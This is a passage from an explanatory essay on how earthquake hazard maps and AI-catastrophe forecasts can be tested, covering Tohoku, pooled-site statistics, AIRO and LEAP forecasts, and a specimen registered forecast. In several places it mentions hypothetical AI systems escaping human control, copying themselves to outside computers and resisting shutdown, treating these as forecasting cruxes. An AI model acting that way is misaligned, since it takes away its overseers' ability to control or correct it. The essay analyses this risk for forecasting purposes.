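The California experiment provides strong evidence about moderate earthquakes and their aftershocks, but much weaker evidence about the earthquakes that destroy cities. If b is 1, a sample of 597 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more should include about five of magnitude 6 or more, and has only a 40% chance of including any of magnitude 7 or more. A model could therefore be badly wrong about the largest earthquakes and still do well. The experiment also tested forecasts of where and when earthquakes happen, whereas engineers need to know how hard the ground will shake.

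### Many sites instead of many centuries

To test forecasts of shaking, seismologists can pool sites. A thousand sites observed for 50 years provide 50,000 site-years of data. On a map with a 475-year return period, each site has a 10% chance of shaking above the mapped level at least once in 50 years, so 10% of the sites should exceed it in that time. Mak and Schorlemmer pooled sites within California and, separately, within the central and eastern United States to check four versions of the US national map against shaking since 2000, most of which came after the maps. *Territorial exceedance of probabilistic seismic hazard from ShakeMap data* applies the idea to Italy, measuring the fraction of the country where estimated shaking has exceeded the map at least once.

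Pooling works less well than the number of sites suggests, because one earthquake shakes many sites at once. The expected share is still 10%, but the actual share can stray much further from it. If n sites have an average correlation of ρ with one another, they carry as much information about the share as this many independent sites:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With an average correlation of 0.1, 1,000 sites are equivalent to about ten independent ones. A seismologist who assumed all 1,000 were independent would expect a share of 10%, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point. The correct standard deviation is about 9.5 points, so a share of 25% would be unremarkable. Adding more sites in the same region would not help, because at that correlation even a million sites are equivalent to only ten independent ones.

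Stein, Spencer and Brooks (2015) point out in *Metrics for Assessing Earthquake-Hazard Map Performance* that a map can also correctly predict the share of sites where shaking exceeds the mapped level while being wrong about how strong the shaking is. A town where shaking slightly exceeds the mapped level counts the same as one where it is five times that level. A map whose levels are far too high in the north and far too low in the south could still be exceeded at the expected 10% of its sites.

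Brooks, Stein and Spencer (2015), in *Comparing the Performance of Japan's Earthquake Hazard Maps to Uniform and Randomized Maps*, found that which maps performed best depended on the measure used. They compared Japan's official maps with maps that gave the whole country the same hazard and maps that randomly shuffled the official values among places. The uniform and shuffled maps better predicted the share of sites where shaking would exceed the mapped level, but the official maps had a smaller squared difference between predicted and observed shaking. Presumably the official maps were roughly right about which places shake hardest but wrong about the overall level.

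### The dispute over hazard maps

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake off Tohoku, in northeastern Japan, brought strong, damaging shaking to the area and caused a tsunami that killed more than 19,000 people. The government's hazard map from the previous year had given the area less than a 0.1% chance of such shaking in the next 30 years, or about once in 30,000 years.

Stein, Geller and Liu (2012), in *Why earthquake hazard maps often fail and what to do about it*, traced the error to an assumption about the largest possible earthquake. The mapmakers had divided the offshore trench into segments and assumed the segments would not break together. For one stretch, they gave a 99% chance of a magnitude 7.5 earthquake within 30 years. In 2011, five segments broke at once and released about 150 times as much energy as a magnitude 7.5 earthquake.

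The assumption that a magnitude 9 earthquake would not strike off Tohoku was based on a small sample. It had seemed reasonable because a 1980 study of trenches around the world had found magnitude 9 earthquakes only where young crust was sinking quickly, and the crust off Tohoku is old. But such earthquakes happen less than once a decade worldwide, and instruments had measured them reliably only since about 1950. The apparent rule had already failed in 2004, when a magnitude 9.3 earthquake struck off Sumatra, where the rule allowed only about magnitude 8. Geologists had also found deposits from a huge tsunami that hit the Tohoku coast in 869. The mapmakers had not yet taken this evidence into account.

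Stein and colleagues argued that Tohoku was not an isolated case. The magnitude 7.9 Wenchuan earthquake, which killed more than 80,000 people in China in 2008, occurred on a fault that a map had shown as low hazard because it had been quiet recently. Satellite measurements showed the ground moving by 1 to 3 millimetres a year across the fault, enough to build up to a large earthquake over many centuries. The 2010 earthquake in Haiti also struck a fault mapped as low hazard because the short record of recent earthquakes there was quiet.

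Stein and colleagues listed four reasons why a map can fail: bad physics, bad assumptions, bad data and bad luck. Strong shaking can occur even where a map gives it a small probability, so a single surprise doesn't formally refute the map. But the researchers thought there had been too many surprises for luck to explain, and they wanted seismologists to test maps against simple alternatives, such as a map with the same hazard everywhere. Geller had gone further in 2011 and called for Japan to discard its map and the methods behind it.

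Defenders of the method thought the critics had misread the maps. Arthur Frankel, a seismologist at the USGS, argued in *Comment on "Why earthquake hazard maps often fail and what to do about it"* (2013) that the earthquakes the critics cited were low-probability events that probabilistic maps allow for. Geller's main evidence was that Japan's deadly earthquakes since 1979 had struck places with relatively low mapped hazard. Hanks, Beroza and Toda (2012) objected in *Have recent earthquakes exposed flaws in or misunderstandings of probabilistic seismic hazard analysis?* that this confused the occurrence of earthquakes with calculations of ground shaking.

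Another weakness of Geller's evidence is that low-hazard places often outnumber high-hazard ones. Suppose a country has 900 towns with a 1% chance of strong shaking and 100 towns with a 5% chance. Even if the hazard map is perfect, we should expect strong shaking in nine low-hazard towns and five high-hazard towns, so most of the shaken towns would be where the map showed little danger. Stein and colleagues acknowledge a similar bias in a worldwide comparison they cite, which covered only places where large earthquakes had happened.

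Still, bad luck is a poor explanation for Tohoku. A forecast of such shaking there once in 1,000 years, roughly the time between the tsunamis of 869 and 2011, would have given it 30 times the probability that the map did. The evidence that the mapmakers left out also pointed to a larger earthquake than they had assumed. This is a good reason to reject their assumption about the trench, but a much weaker reason to reject PSHA, because the same calculation with a larger maximum magnitude would have given a higher hazard.

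In *Why is Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis (PSHA) still used?*, Mulargia, Stark and Geller (2017) argued that governments and industry had relied on PSHA for almost 50 years without validating it by objective tests, and that its assumptions conflict with what seismologists now know about earthquakes.

### How far a correct map can miss

To judge whether a hazard map has failed, seismologists need to know how badly a correct map can perform. In *Insights into earthquake hazard map performance from shaking history simulations*, Vanneste, Stein and colleagues (2018) tested this with two imaginary regions where every assumption of the map was true. One was quiet, like northwestern Europe, and the other had 100 times as many earthquakes, like California. For each region, they simulated 10,000 histories of shaking, each 2,500 years long, and compared them with the region's map.

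On average, the simulations matched the map. After 50 years, shaking had exceeded the level with a 500-year return period at about 10% of sites, as the formula predicts. This shows that the software does the calculation correctly. But in the quiet region, the share of sites where shaking exceeded that level ranged from almost zero to about 90% across individual simulated histories, even though the map was exactly right.

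The large scatter came from rare, large earthquakes. In the quiet region, the mapped level of shaking is low, so shaking from a single earthquake of about magnitude 6 exceeds it at 12% of the sites on average. Most 50-year periods have no such earthquake, and the share of sites where shaking exceeds the mapped level is then small. In the active region, the mapped level is much higher, and shaking from an earthquake of the same size exceeds it at only 0.24% of the sites.

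Vanneste and colleagues also calculated how wrong a hazard map could be without 50 years of records revealing the error. In the active region, a map could be about 20% too low or 30% too high. In the quiet region, it could be 93% too low or more than 200% too high. Testing over a larger area would help, since it would include more earthquakes.

These limits are optimistic because the simulated maps had the right faults, rates and shaking models. Vanneste and colleagues concluded that the failure at Tohoku did reflect a poor choice of inputs, but that records are often too short to tell whether a map is bad or the mismatch is due to chance.

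### Maps that seemed too high

After 2011, most critics worried that maps underestimated the danger. Salditch, Gallahue and colleagues (2024), in *Why do seismic hazard models worldwide appear to overpredict historical intensity observations?*, found the opposite when they compared maps with centuries of historical records. In all five places, far fewer sites had exceeded the mapped level than the formula predicts:

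| Place | Years of records | Return period of map | Expected share of sites | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 162 | 475 years | 29% | 6% |
| Japan | 510 | 475 years | 66% | 27% |
| Nepal | 379 | 475 years | 55% | 7% |
| France | 507 | 475 years | 66% | 34% |
| Italy | 1,008 | 2,500 years | 33% | 3% |

Correct maps should be too high about as often as too low, so the chance that five independent maps would all be too high is only one in 32. Because different teams had made the maps and collected the records, this result suggested an error common to all five comparisons.

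Salditch and colleagues tested several explanations for the gap, mainly with the Californian data. Allowing for soft soil tended to widen it slightly. The historical record misses many small earthquakes, and leaving these out of the calculation narrowed the gap by 10% to 15%. Using the median of the models instead of the mean narrowed it by about 10%.

Most of the gap came from converting between two scales. Hazard maps give shaking as acceleration or velocity, but for earthquakes before about 1900, researchers have only reports of what people felt and which buildings fell. They turn these reports into a number called intensity. To compare the two, they convert acceleration into intensity with an equation that works well for the typical shaking an earthquake produces but gives too high an intensity for unusually strong shaking, which contributes most of the hazard that building codes consider.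 Correcting this error closed 40% to 70% of the gap in California.

Seth Stein, one of the researchers, had helped start the dispute. He said in *Do earthquake hazard maps predict higher shaking than actually occurred?* (2024), "Now it looks like there's no fundamental problem with them," though he added that individual maps could still be too high or too low. The evidence supports his view, but less firmly outside California, where Salditch and colleagues expect but have not shown that a better equation would have a similar effect. The result also doesn't excuse the Tohoku map, because maps can be about right on average and still badly underestimate the hazard on a particular coast.

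### Rocks, lake beds and physical limits

In the 1990s, the American seismologist James Brune began using precariously balanced rocks as evidence that some sites had gone thousands of years without strong shaking. These boulders stand on narrow bases, and strong shaking would topple them. A simple rectangular block begins to rock when the sideways acceleration, in units of g, exceeds its width divided by its height. A block half a metre wide and a metre and a half tall therefore begins to rock at about 0.33 g, but needs somewhat stronger or longer shaking to fall over.

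Geologists can estimate how long a rock has been precariously balanced by measuring isotopes that cosmic rays produce in exposed stone. Suppose a rock has been balanced for 10,000 years, and a hazard map implies that shaking strong enough to topple it comes once in 2,000 years. If the map is right, the chance that the rock would still be standing is e^(−5), or 0.7%. The rock's survival is strong evidence that the map overstates the hazard at that spot, even if no seismometer has recorded a large earthquake there.

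The method has three weaknesses. The rock may have become fragile only recently, as soil wore away from its base, which would make the test period much shorter than it seems. Geologists look for rocks that are still standing, and some would survive by luck even if the map were right. A balanced rock can only show that a map overstates the hazard. If the map understates it, the rock has fallen, and it is hard to tell what knocked it over.

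Strong shaking disturbs the mud on a lake bed and leaves a distinctive layer, so lake sediment can show whether a hazard forecast is too high or too low. *Validation of seismic hazard curves using a calibrated 14 ka lacustrine record* uses 14,000 years of sediment in the Austrian Alps to check hazard estimates there. Over that time, shaking with a 475-year return period should have happened about 29 times. But the record comes from a small area and includes only shaking strong enough to disturb the lake bed.

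Such checks were badly needed at Yucca Mountain, the planned nuclear waste store, where analysts had calculated ground motions of up to 20 g. Brune and his colleagues found balanced rocks nearby, whose survival was evidence against extreme shaking in the recent geological past.

The strength of rock limits how fast the ground can move, which provides a separate check on hazard forecasts. In 2007, D. J. Andrews, Thomas Hanks and J. W. Whitney of the USGS used rock strength to calculate that the ground at the depth of the planned store could not move sideways faster than 3.6 metres a second. At rates below one in a million a year, the average hazard curve gave speeds above that limit. If their calculation is right, that part of the curve described shaking that cannot happen.

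The mountain's volcanic rock is also evidence. It is nearly 13 million years old and contains cavities that strong enough shaking would crush. If shaking of a given strength would have crushed them and they are intact, the rule of three puts its rate below about one in four million a year. No human record could give a bound nearly that low, but this one depends on engineers knowing how much shaking the cavities can withstand.

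### Testing a whole set of models

When a logic tree gives many different hazard estimates, a tester can compare the data with the average estimate or with the whole set. Marzocchi and Montanari distinguish two tests that use independent data, meaning data that played no part in building the model. Calibration compares those data with a single forecast, while validation compares them with the whole set of forecasts, including the disagreement among them. They call the result mere consistency if the data are not independent.

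The difference between consistency and calibration matters because a bad model can fit the data used to build it. Bakun and Lindh's line closely fitted the Parkfield earthquakes because they had drawn it through those dates, but it missed the next earthquake by more than 16 years. In Marzocchi and Montanari's terms, the close fit showed consistency and the miss was a failed calibration test. Bayona and colleagues call their Californian models "consistent" with the earthquakes, but they tested the models on later data, so their tests count as calibration under these definitions. Marzocchi and Montanari warn that seismologists often have so few data that they can check only consistency. Such a check can reveal a bad model, but passing it is only weak evidence that a model is good.

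Marzocchi and Jordan devised a way to validate a whole set of models, using the distribution fitted to the models' estimates of a long-run frequency. The tester starts from the hypothesis that the true frequency is a random draw from this distribution, then calculates how surprising the observations would be if that were true. If they would be very surprising, the set probably contains an ontological error.

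For example, suppose the tester records whether shaking exceeds 0.3 g in 50 years at each of 20 similar, widely separated sites, and the models' estimates average 10% with a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points. The tester can calculate the chance of each result for the average alone and for the full distribution:

| Sites that exceed 0.3 g | Chance of at least this many, using only the 10% average | Chance of at least this many, using the whole distribution |
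|---|---|---|
| 5 of 20 | 4.3% | 10.2% |
| 8 of 20 | 0.04% | 1.2% |

With a threshold of 5%, five exceedances would be enough to reject the average but not the set, because some of the models predicted a higher frequency. Eight would be enough to reject the set as well. The seismologists would then need a new model, because changing the weights on the old ones would not be enough.

A wide distribution is harder to reject. If a team gave every frequency from 0 to 100% equal weight, every count from 0 to 20 would be equally likely, and almost no result would be evidence against the forecast. The team would have admitted its ignorance, but its forecast would be of little use to an engineer. Marzocchi and Jordan therefore want severe tests, which a wrong model would probably fail. They also prefer to test the distribution as it stood before the new data arrived, because updating it first would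 move it towards the observations and make an error harder to see.

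## What tests could an AI catastrophe forecast fail?

Seismologists can reject a hazard map without waiting for the largest earthquake by checking it against smaller earthquakes and across many places at once. For AI, the nearest equivalent is a forecaster's record on other unlikely events. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no realistic record would be long enough to show that a forecaster exaggerates rare dangers.

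### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does the same, except that she says 1% whenever the true probability is lower, even if it is one in a million. F is the better forecaster, but for F to have a 95% chance of outscoring G, each would have to answer about a hundred million questions under the logarithmic score, or about a trillion under the Brier score.

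The numbers are this large mainly because F and G answer different questions. Their forecasts follow different rules only on the 1% of questions where the true probability is below 1%, so F's average advantage is tiny. Each forecaster's score also depends heavily on whether she got easy or hard questions, and averaging out that luck takes a very large sample.

If both forecasters answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out. Call G's floor q, and take a question with a true probability p below q. If the event doesn't happen, F's logarithmic score is better by about q − p. If it does happen, G's is better by ln(q/p). Averaged over all questions, F's advantage is:

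mean gap ≈ ∫₀^q [(q − p) − p ln(q/p)] dp = q²/2 − q²/4 = q²/4

The average of the squared gap, which measures how much luck remains, is also about q²/4. F has a 95% chance of being ahead once the expected total gap is 1.645 standard deviations above zero, which takes this many questions:

N ≈ 1.645² × (q²/4) / (q²/4)² = 10.8/q²

With q at 1%, N is about 108,000. The same calculation for the Brier score gives about 8/q², or 80,000. An examiner can reduce the number further by asking only about events with true probabilities below 1%, since the other questions provide no evidence about the floor.

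| Questions | Needed with the logarithmic score | Needed with the Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different for each forecaster | about 100 million | about 1 trillion |
| Shared, true probabilities from 0 to 1 | about 110,000 | about 80,000 |
| Shared, all true probabilities below 1% | about 1,100 | about 800 |

The last row is approximate, because only five or six of the 1,100 events would happen. Larger exaggerations take fewer questions to detect. If every event had a true probability of one in a million and G said 1%, about 300 questions with no events would favor the true probability over hers by twenty to one.

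An examiner could ask 1,100 questions about unlikely events, such as whether particular banks will fail or particular dams will burst this month. But such events tend to happen together, as bank failures do in a financial crisis. If the outcomes had an average correlation of just 0.01, the 1,100 questions would be equivalent to about 92 independent ones, by the formula seismologists use for pooled sites.

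A forecaster's good record on banks and dams might also fail to carry over to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that nobody would believe a forecaster's prediction of an alien landing just because she had called elections correctly. This is the stronger part of their case, because an examiner can detect a general habit of exaggerating small probabilities but has no set of AI catastrophes, similar enough to be exchangeable, to check whether a forecaster exaggerates the probability of those.

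They also suspect that scoring rules push forecasts upwards, because a forecaster who gives too low a probability to something that happens is penalized far more than one who goes too high. An unsure forecaster would then choose the high end of her range. But a proper scoring rule rewards her for reporting the mean. If she thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million, she should report about 0.5%. That looks high beside one in a million, but it is the right probability given her beliefs.

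### Contradictions

Anyone can check today whether a forecaster's numbers are consistent with one another. The chance of a catastrophe by 2050 can't be lower than the chance by 2030. The chance of extinction can't exceed the chance that at least a tenth of humanity dies, and the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI can't exceed the chance of one from any cause. A set of forecasts that breaks one of these rules contains a mistake, whatever happens.

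The forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute collected from four language models in September 2026 for its AIRO dashboard obey all the rules they can be checked against:

| By | AI catastrophe | Catastrophe from any cause | Implied yearly chance of AI catastrophe since the previous date |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2027 | 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| End of 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% | 0.14% |
| End of 2050 | 6% | 8.5% | 0.29% |
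| End of 2100 | 12.3% | 19% | 0.14% |

The last column implies that the yearly danger will rise fourteenfold after the first year, double again after 2030 and halve after 2050. That could be right if dangerous abilities arrive around 2028 and people later learn to control them. It can also be checked. The forecast for the next 12 months should climb towards 0.14% over the next few years, and at the end of 2029 it must equal the forecast for 2030, because both will then cover the same year. If the 12-month figure stays at 0.01% until then while the 2050 figure stays at 6%, the predicted rise in danger will have stayed a few years away the whole time.

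Another test is whether forecasts for different scenarios are consistent with the overall forecast. In LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the median expert gave a 1% chance of catastrophe by 2050 if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. The overall forecast was 2%. If those were the only two scenarios, these forecasts would imply a 25% chance of rapid progress. The forecasts for 2030 imply 24%, but those for 2100 imply 38%. These figures should match, because the chance of rapid progress by 2030 doesn't depend on the date used in the catastrophe question. The mismatch is a good reason to check each expert's forecasts separately, though it doesn't prove a mistake, since medians from a whole panel don't have to add up as one person's answers do and there are scenarios between slow and rapid.

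Passing proves little. A forecaster who answers 90% to every question, or 0%, never contradicts herself.

### Smaller harms

If small and large AI harms lie on one severity curve, a forecaster who is badly wrong about the small ones is probably wrong about the large ones too. LEAP's figures suggest that its experts don't think the harms lie on one curve. Their median forecast was 62% for an event by 2050 in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and 2% for the death of a tenth of humanity. Converted to rates, these forecasts make the smaller event only about 48 times as frequent as the larger one, although 800 million deaths is 16 million times as many as 50.

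A power law through those two points would have an exponent of about 0.23, making events ten times as deadly only 1.7 times as rare. Henderson and colleagues found an exponent of 0.74 for the sizes of cyber events. If AI deaths followed a power law with that exponent, the experts' 62% would imply a chance of about one in 220,000 for the larger event by 2050, but the experts gave it 2%. Most of the experts' 2% must therefore come from something they don't regard as a scaled-up accident, such as AI systems escaping human control.

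This limits what small disasters can refute. The experts' answers imply about a 31% chance of an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2035. Several such events by then would show that the experts had been too optimistic about accidents and attacks, but would barely test their view of loss of control.

Asking forecasters about intermediate death tolls would help. The power law with an exponent of 0.23 gives a 9% chance by 2050 of an event that kills at least a million people. If an expert puts that chance at 2.5%, and the chance of an event that kills a tenth of humanity at 2%, her forecasts imply that four in five AI disasters that kill at least a million people will kill a tenth of humanity. Other people can then ask her why she expects so many to escalate, and look for evidence about it.

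Some harms are common enough to count every year. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. Reported losses grew about 27% a year from 2022 to 2025. Another year at that rate would bring them to about $27 billion, which would not clearly favour either forecast. The forecasts for 2031, $46 billion and $70 billion, are easier to tell apart. Even then, a miss would mainly discredit the experts' views on fraud.

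### Warning signs named in advance

A forecaster can also state how her probability will change if something observable happens. The experts in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* put the yearly chance of an epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained abilities such as matching top virologists. If a model then matches the virologists and a forecaster who made that prediction still says 0.3%, she has failed her own test.

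Her conditional forecast also limits how likely she can think the warning sign is. If the 0.3% covers every level of ability that models might reach, and the risk is 1.5% when the sign appears, she can't consistently give the sign more than a 20% chance of appearing. If she gave it 30%, the cases where it appears would contribute 0.45%, which is more than her total.

AIRO's conditional forecasts can be tested sooner. They depend on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines AI models' results on many tests into one score. On 10 September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's four models gave a median forecast of 176 for the best score six months later. Each model also forecast the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 assuming a score at its own 75th percentile, which it gave a one-in-four chance of being exceeded. That assumption raised the catastrophe forecasts by a median factor of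 1.42, which would take the 0.47% to about 0.67%. In March 2027, readers can compare the actual score with the models' forecasts and check whether the catastrophe forecasts changed as the conditional forecasts implied.

A conditional forecast can be correct without showing what causes what, as *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) explains with an election example. If a bad economy helps the opposition win and then continues, forecasters can correctly predict a bad economy after an opposition victory, even if the victory does no harm. Similarly, high AI scores and high risk might both result from companies racing one another. Holding scores down without stopping the race might then do little to reduce the risk.

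According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute is studying this problem with a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on to see what the change caused, then compare that with the forecasts. A game is much simpler than the world, but it may show how much worse forecasters are at causal questions than at ordinary ones.

### How much could near-term evidence settle?

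In spring 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration also tried to measure how much observable events could narrow the disagreement between sceptics and worried specialists. At the start, the median forecast of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.10% among the sceptics and 25% among the worried participants. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median worried participant for 31. The groups learned to summarise each other's arguments well, but their median forecasts ended at 0.12% and 20%.

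The participants' main task was to find cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's minds. Most of the questions would resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics had little faith in theoretical arguments but said that such a finding would make them more worried. The worried participants said they would worry less if years went by without one.

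For the median pair of participants, the organisers expected one of the top cruxes to close 1.2 percentage points of a 22.7-point gap, or about 5%. Twenty such questions wouldn't close the whole gap, because their answers overlap. An AI system that can copy itself is also more likely to show other dangerous abilities, so people who already know it can copy itself would learn less from finding those other abilities. The organisers did not measure how much the questions overlap.

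The study's design partly explains this result. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that if a single question could settle a large disagreement, people would probably disagree less already. The organisers also chose participants from the extremes, and people nearer the middle might change their forecasts more. Still, the two groups mostly found different questions informative. The most informative questions for the worried group were about whether researchers can align AI, while those for the sceptics were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. Questions about AI's near-term economic effects, and about many of its abilities, would not have changed either group's forecasts much.

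The groups also disagreed about when AI will replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Nothing that happens by 2030 can directly show which group is right.

### Accuracy on AI progress

Forecasts of AI progress are much easier to grade, and many came due in 2026. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of these forecasts with what happened. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, which was more than most forecasters expected. AI reached 94% by September. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, but they were already at $100 billion in July.

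The largest miss was in mathematical research. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would not solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions, until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026. That summer, according to Alexander, leading human and AI forecasters still gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one within the year.

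Some forecasts overestimated the pace of AI progress. AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025, described AI reaching superintelligence during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by two of its creators, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later data raised this to about 75%. Todd points out that most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

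These results count against the view that catastrophe is unlikely because AI will improve slowly. LEAP's forecasts suggest that if the median expert became certain that progress was rapid, her forecast for 2050 would rise from 2% to 5%. That substantial increase would still leave her far below the worried group in the 2023 study. The sceptics in that study already gave powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, so its arrival would not refute them.

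A forecaster who predicts AI's abilities well may predict people's responses to them poorly. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, an earlier set of predictions by Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo correctly predicted chatbots, models that write notes to themselves and AI agents, but most of the political and cultural predictions failed. Whether a dangerous system leads to a catastrophe depends heavily on politics, so a good record on technical predictions is seriously limited as evidence that someone can forecast a catastrophe.

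Narayanan and Kapoor accept that success in forecasting AI milestones is evidence of future success at the same task, but they worry that the milestones people can grade may matter little. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, but the question defined this by results on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the estimate but thought the definition was too weak for the forecast to be very useful to policymakers.

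### Predicting other forecasters

Reciprocal scoring, which the 2022 tournament used for forecasts about distant dates, rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. Forecasts can therefore be scored within weeks instead of decades. Researchers have tested it on some real-world questions, such as the effects of Covid-19 policies, and the forecasts were as good as those from ordinary scoring.

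Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the method assumes that extra effort brings forecasters closer to the truth and that they have no easier way to guess one another's answers. Both assumptions were reasonable for Covid-19, because forecasters could study infection data. For AI catastrophe there is much less to study, and since 2023 a participant in a new tournament has been able to look up the published medians of the last one, adjust them slightly for recent news and collect the reward.

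Under reciprocal scoring, a forecaster can fail only at predicting other people's forecasts. If forecasts in the next tournament are closer together, the participants may have found better evidence, or they may simply have read the same report. Organisers could separate these explanations by recruiting some people who had never seen the earlier medians and keeping them apart from the rest. If the two groups still agreed, shared reading would be a less likely explanation.

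The 2023 study gives another reason for caution. For both sides, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Learning from well-informed colleagues may be sensible, but if everyone waits for everyone else, a group can hold its opinion for years without any new evidence about AI.

### What AIRO's record covers

The AIRO dashboard uses AI models instead of human forecasters, which removes some of the practical limits on testing. The dashboard runs every week, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). Each model chooses its own web searches, reads sources and submits probabilities with a short explanation and a list of its main sources. At launch, the models were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.

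The main reason to trust such forecasts is that AI models now do about as well as skilled people on ordinary questions. In July 2026, the institute announced that a model had reached parity with superforecasters on its test, ForecastBench. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) explains that parity here means their results were statistically indistinguishable. Metaculus found a similar result in a separate contest. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points a question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap had been about 20 points a year earlier.

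This validation leaves out most of what AIRO is for. When the institute tested models on conditional questions about a year ago, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones, according to Alexander. The models have also repeatedly underestimated AI progress. And by the calculation with shared questions, a test would need about 100,000 ordinary questions to detect a forecaster who never goes below 1%. AIRO's models do go below 1%, since they gave 0.01% for the next 12 months, but these contests don't show whether that figure should have been 0.1% or 0.001%.

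The four models are also less independent than four separate forecasters would be. They come from two companies and were probably trained on much of the same text. Because they search the web, they can find the human medians, so AIRO's 0.47% for 2030 may be close to the experts' 0.3% partly because the models imitated the human forecasts. The lists of sources should help readers check this. When newer models replace the current ones, the forecast could jump even if the danger hasn't changed. Running the old and new models side by side for a few months would show whether the replacement caused the jump.

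AIRO has one major advantage over human forecasters, which is that a model can answer 1,100 careful questions about rare events and a person could not. The institute could ask its models about the coming year's bank failures and dam bursts, then use the results to check whether the models exaggerate small probabilities in general. This would be the most direct answer available to Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, though it would not test the models on AI catastrophes.

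### A specimen forecast

A forecaster who wanted to make it possible to fail could register something like this, before the period begins. All the numbers are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | The actions of an AI system, or an attack that people could not have carried out without one, directly cause deaths |
| Threshold | More than 1 million deaths within 12 months; financial losses do not count |
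| Horizon | 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2036 |
| Condition | No major government requires a licence to release the most capable AI systems; if one does so before the event, the forecast lapses |
| Probability | 3% |
| Range | Three models of the danger: 0.5% (weight 0.4), 2% (weight 0.4) and 10% (weight 0.2) |
| Other severities | 15% for more than 1,000 deaths; 0.8% for a tenth of humanity |
| Would raise it to 6% | By the end of 2029, two independent testers report that a released AI system copied itself to outside computers and resisted attempts to shut it down (30% chance) |
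| Would lower it to 1.7% | The testers look for this every year and make no such report by then (70% chance) |
| Early check | By the end of 2029, a public register lists 20 to 70 AI-caused losses above $10 million, most likely about 40, of which about four exceed $100 million |

The threshold leaves out money because financial definitions can include events that nobody had in mind. In the comments on *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a summary of online forecasts, one reader noted that technology shares had lost about $1 trillion when the Chinese AI model DeepSeek became popular, and asked whether that counted. The wording of two of the forecast questions did not rule it out. AIRO's forecasts of smaller incidents treat $220 billion in damage as equivalent to 100,000 deaths, so a computer failure that killed nobody could meet the same threshold as an epidemic.

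The condition prevents the forecaster from claiming credit or taking blame for what happens under different laws. But governments are more likely to require licences if AI looks dangerous, so the forecast would apply mostly in worlds where AI looked safe. The forecaster should therefore register a second probability for the case in which governments do require licences.

Her two possible revisions, weighted by their probabilities, have to average to her present forecast of 3% (0.3 × 6% + 0.7 × 1.7% ≈ 3%). If she had promised to go up to 6% after a bad report and stay at 3% without one, she would be contradicting herself, because she would expect her forecast to rise and should have raised it already.

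Her 3% forecast could hardly fail, because if the decade passes without the event, updating the weights on her three models would lower her forecast for another decade like it only to 2.9%. The early check could fail within three years. If the register lists 40 losses above $10 million and ten of them exceed $100 million, a result with less than a 1% chance on her curve, she would have to admit that severe losses are more common than she thought. She should name in advance the people who will settle disputed cases, and publish every revision beside the original with its date and reason, so that she can't quietly move a deadline after missing it.

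## What did the L'Aquila trial decide about communicating hazard?

In October 2012, an Italian judge sentenced six scientists and one civil protection official to six years in prison over their advice before the L'Aquila earthquake. They were not charged with failing to predict it, which nobody knows how to do, although much of the outcry abroad assumed they had been punished for that. Higher courts later cleared everyone except the official.

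### The week before the earthquake

Small earthquakes began near L'Aquila, a city in central Italy, in December 2008. Crispi (2018), in *Disastri naturali e responsabilità penale*, counts about 50 in January, at least 60 in February and more than 100 in March. One on 30 March reached magnitude 4.1. Giampaolo Giuliani was meanwhile warning that a strong earthquake was near, based on his measurements of radon gas. Radon had never proved to be a reliable precursor, and the warning, as Crispi reports it, gave no date or magnitude that anyone could check. On 30 March, the regional civil protection office told the press that it expected no further shocks, which was also a prediction and had no better basis than Giuliani's.

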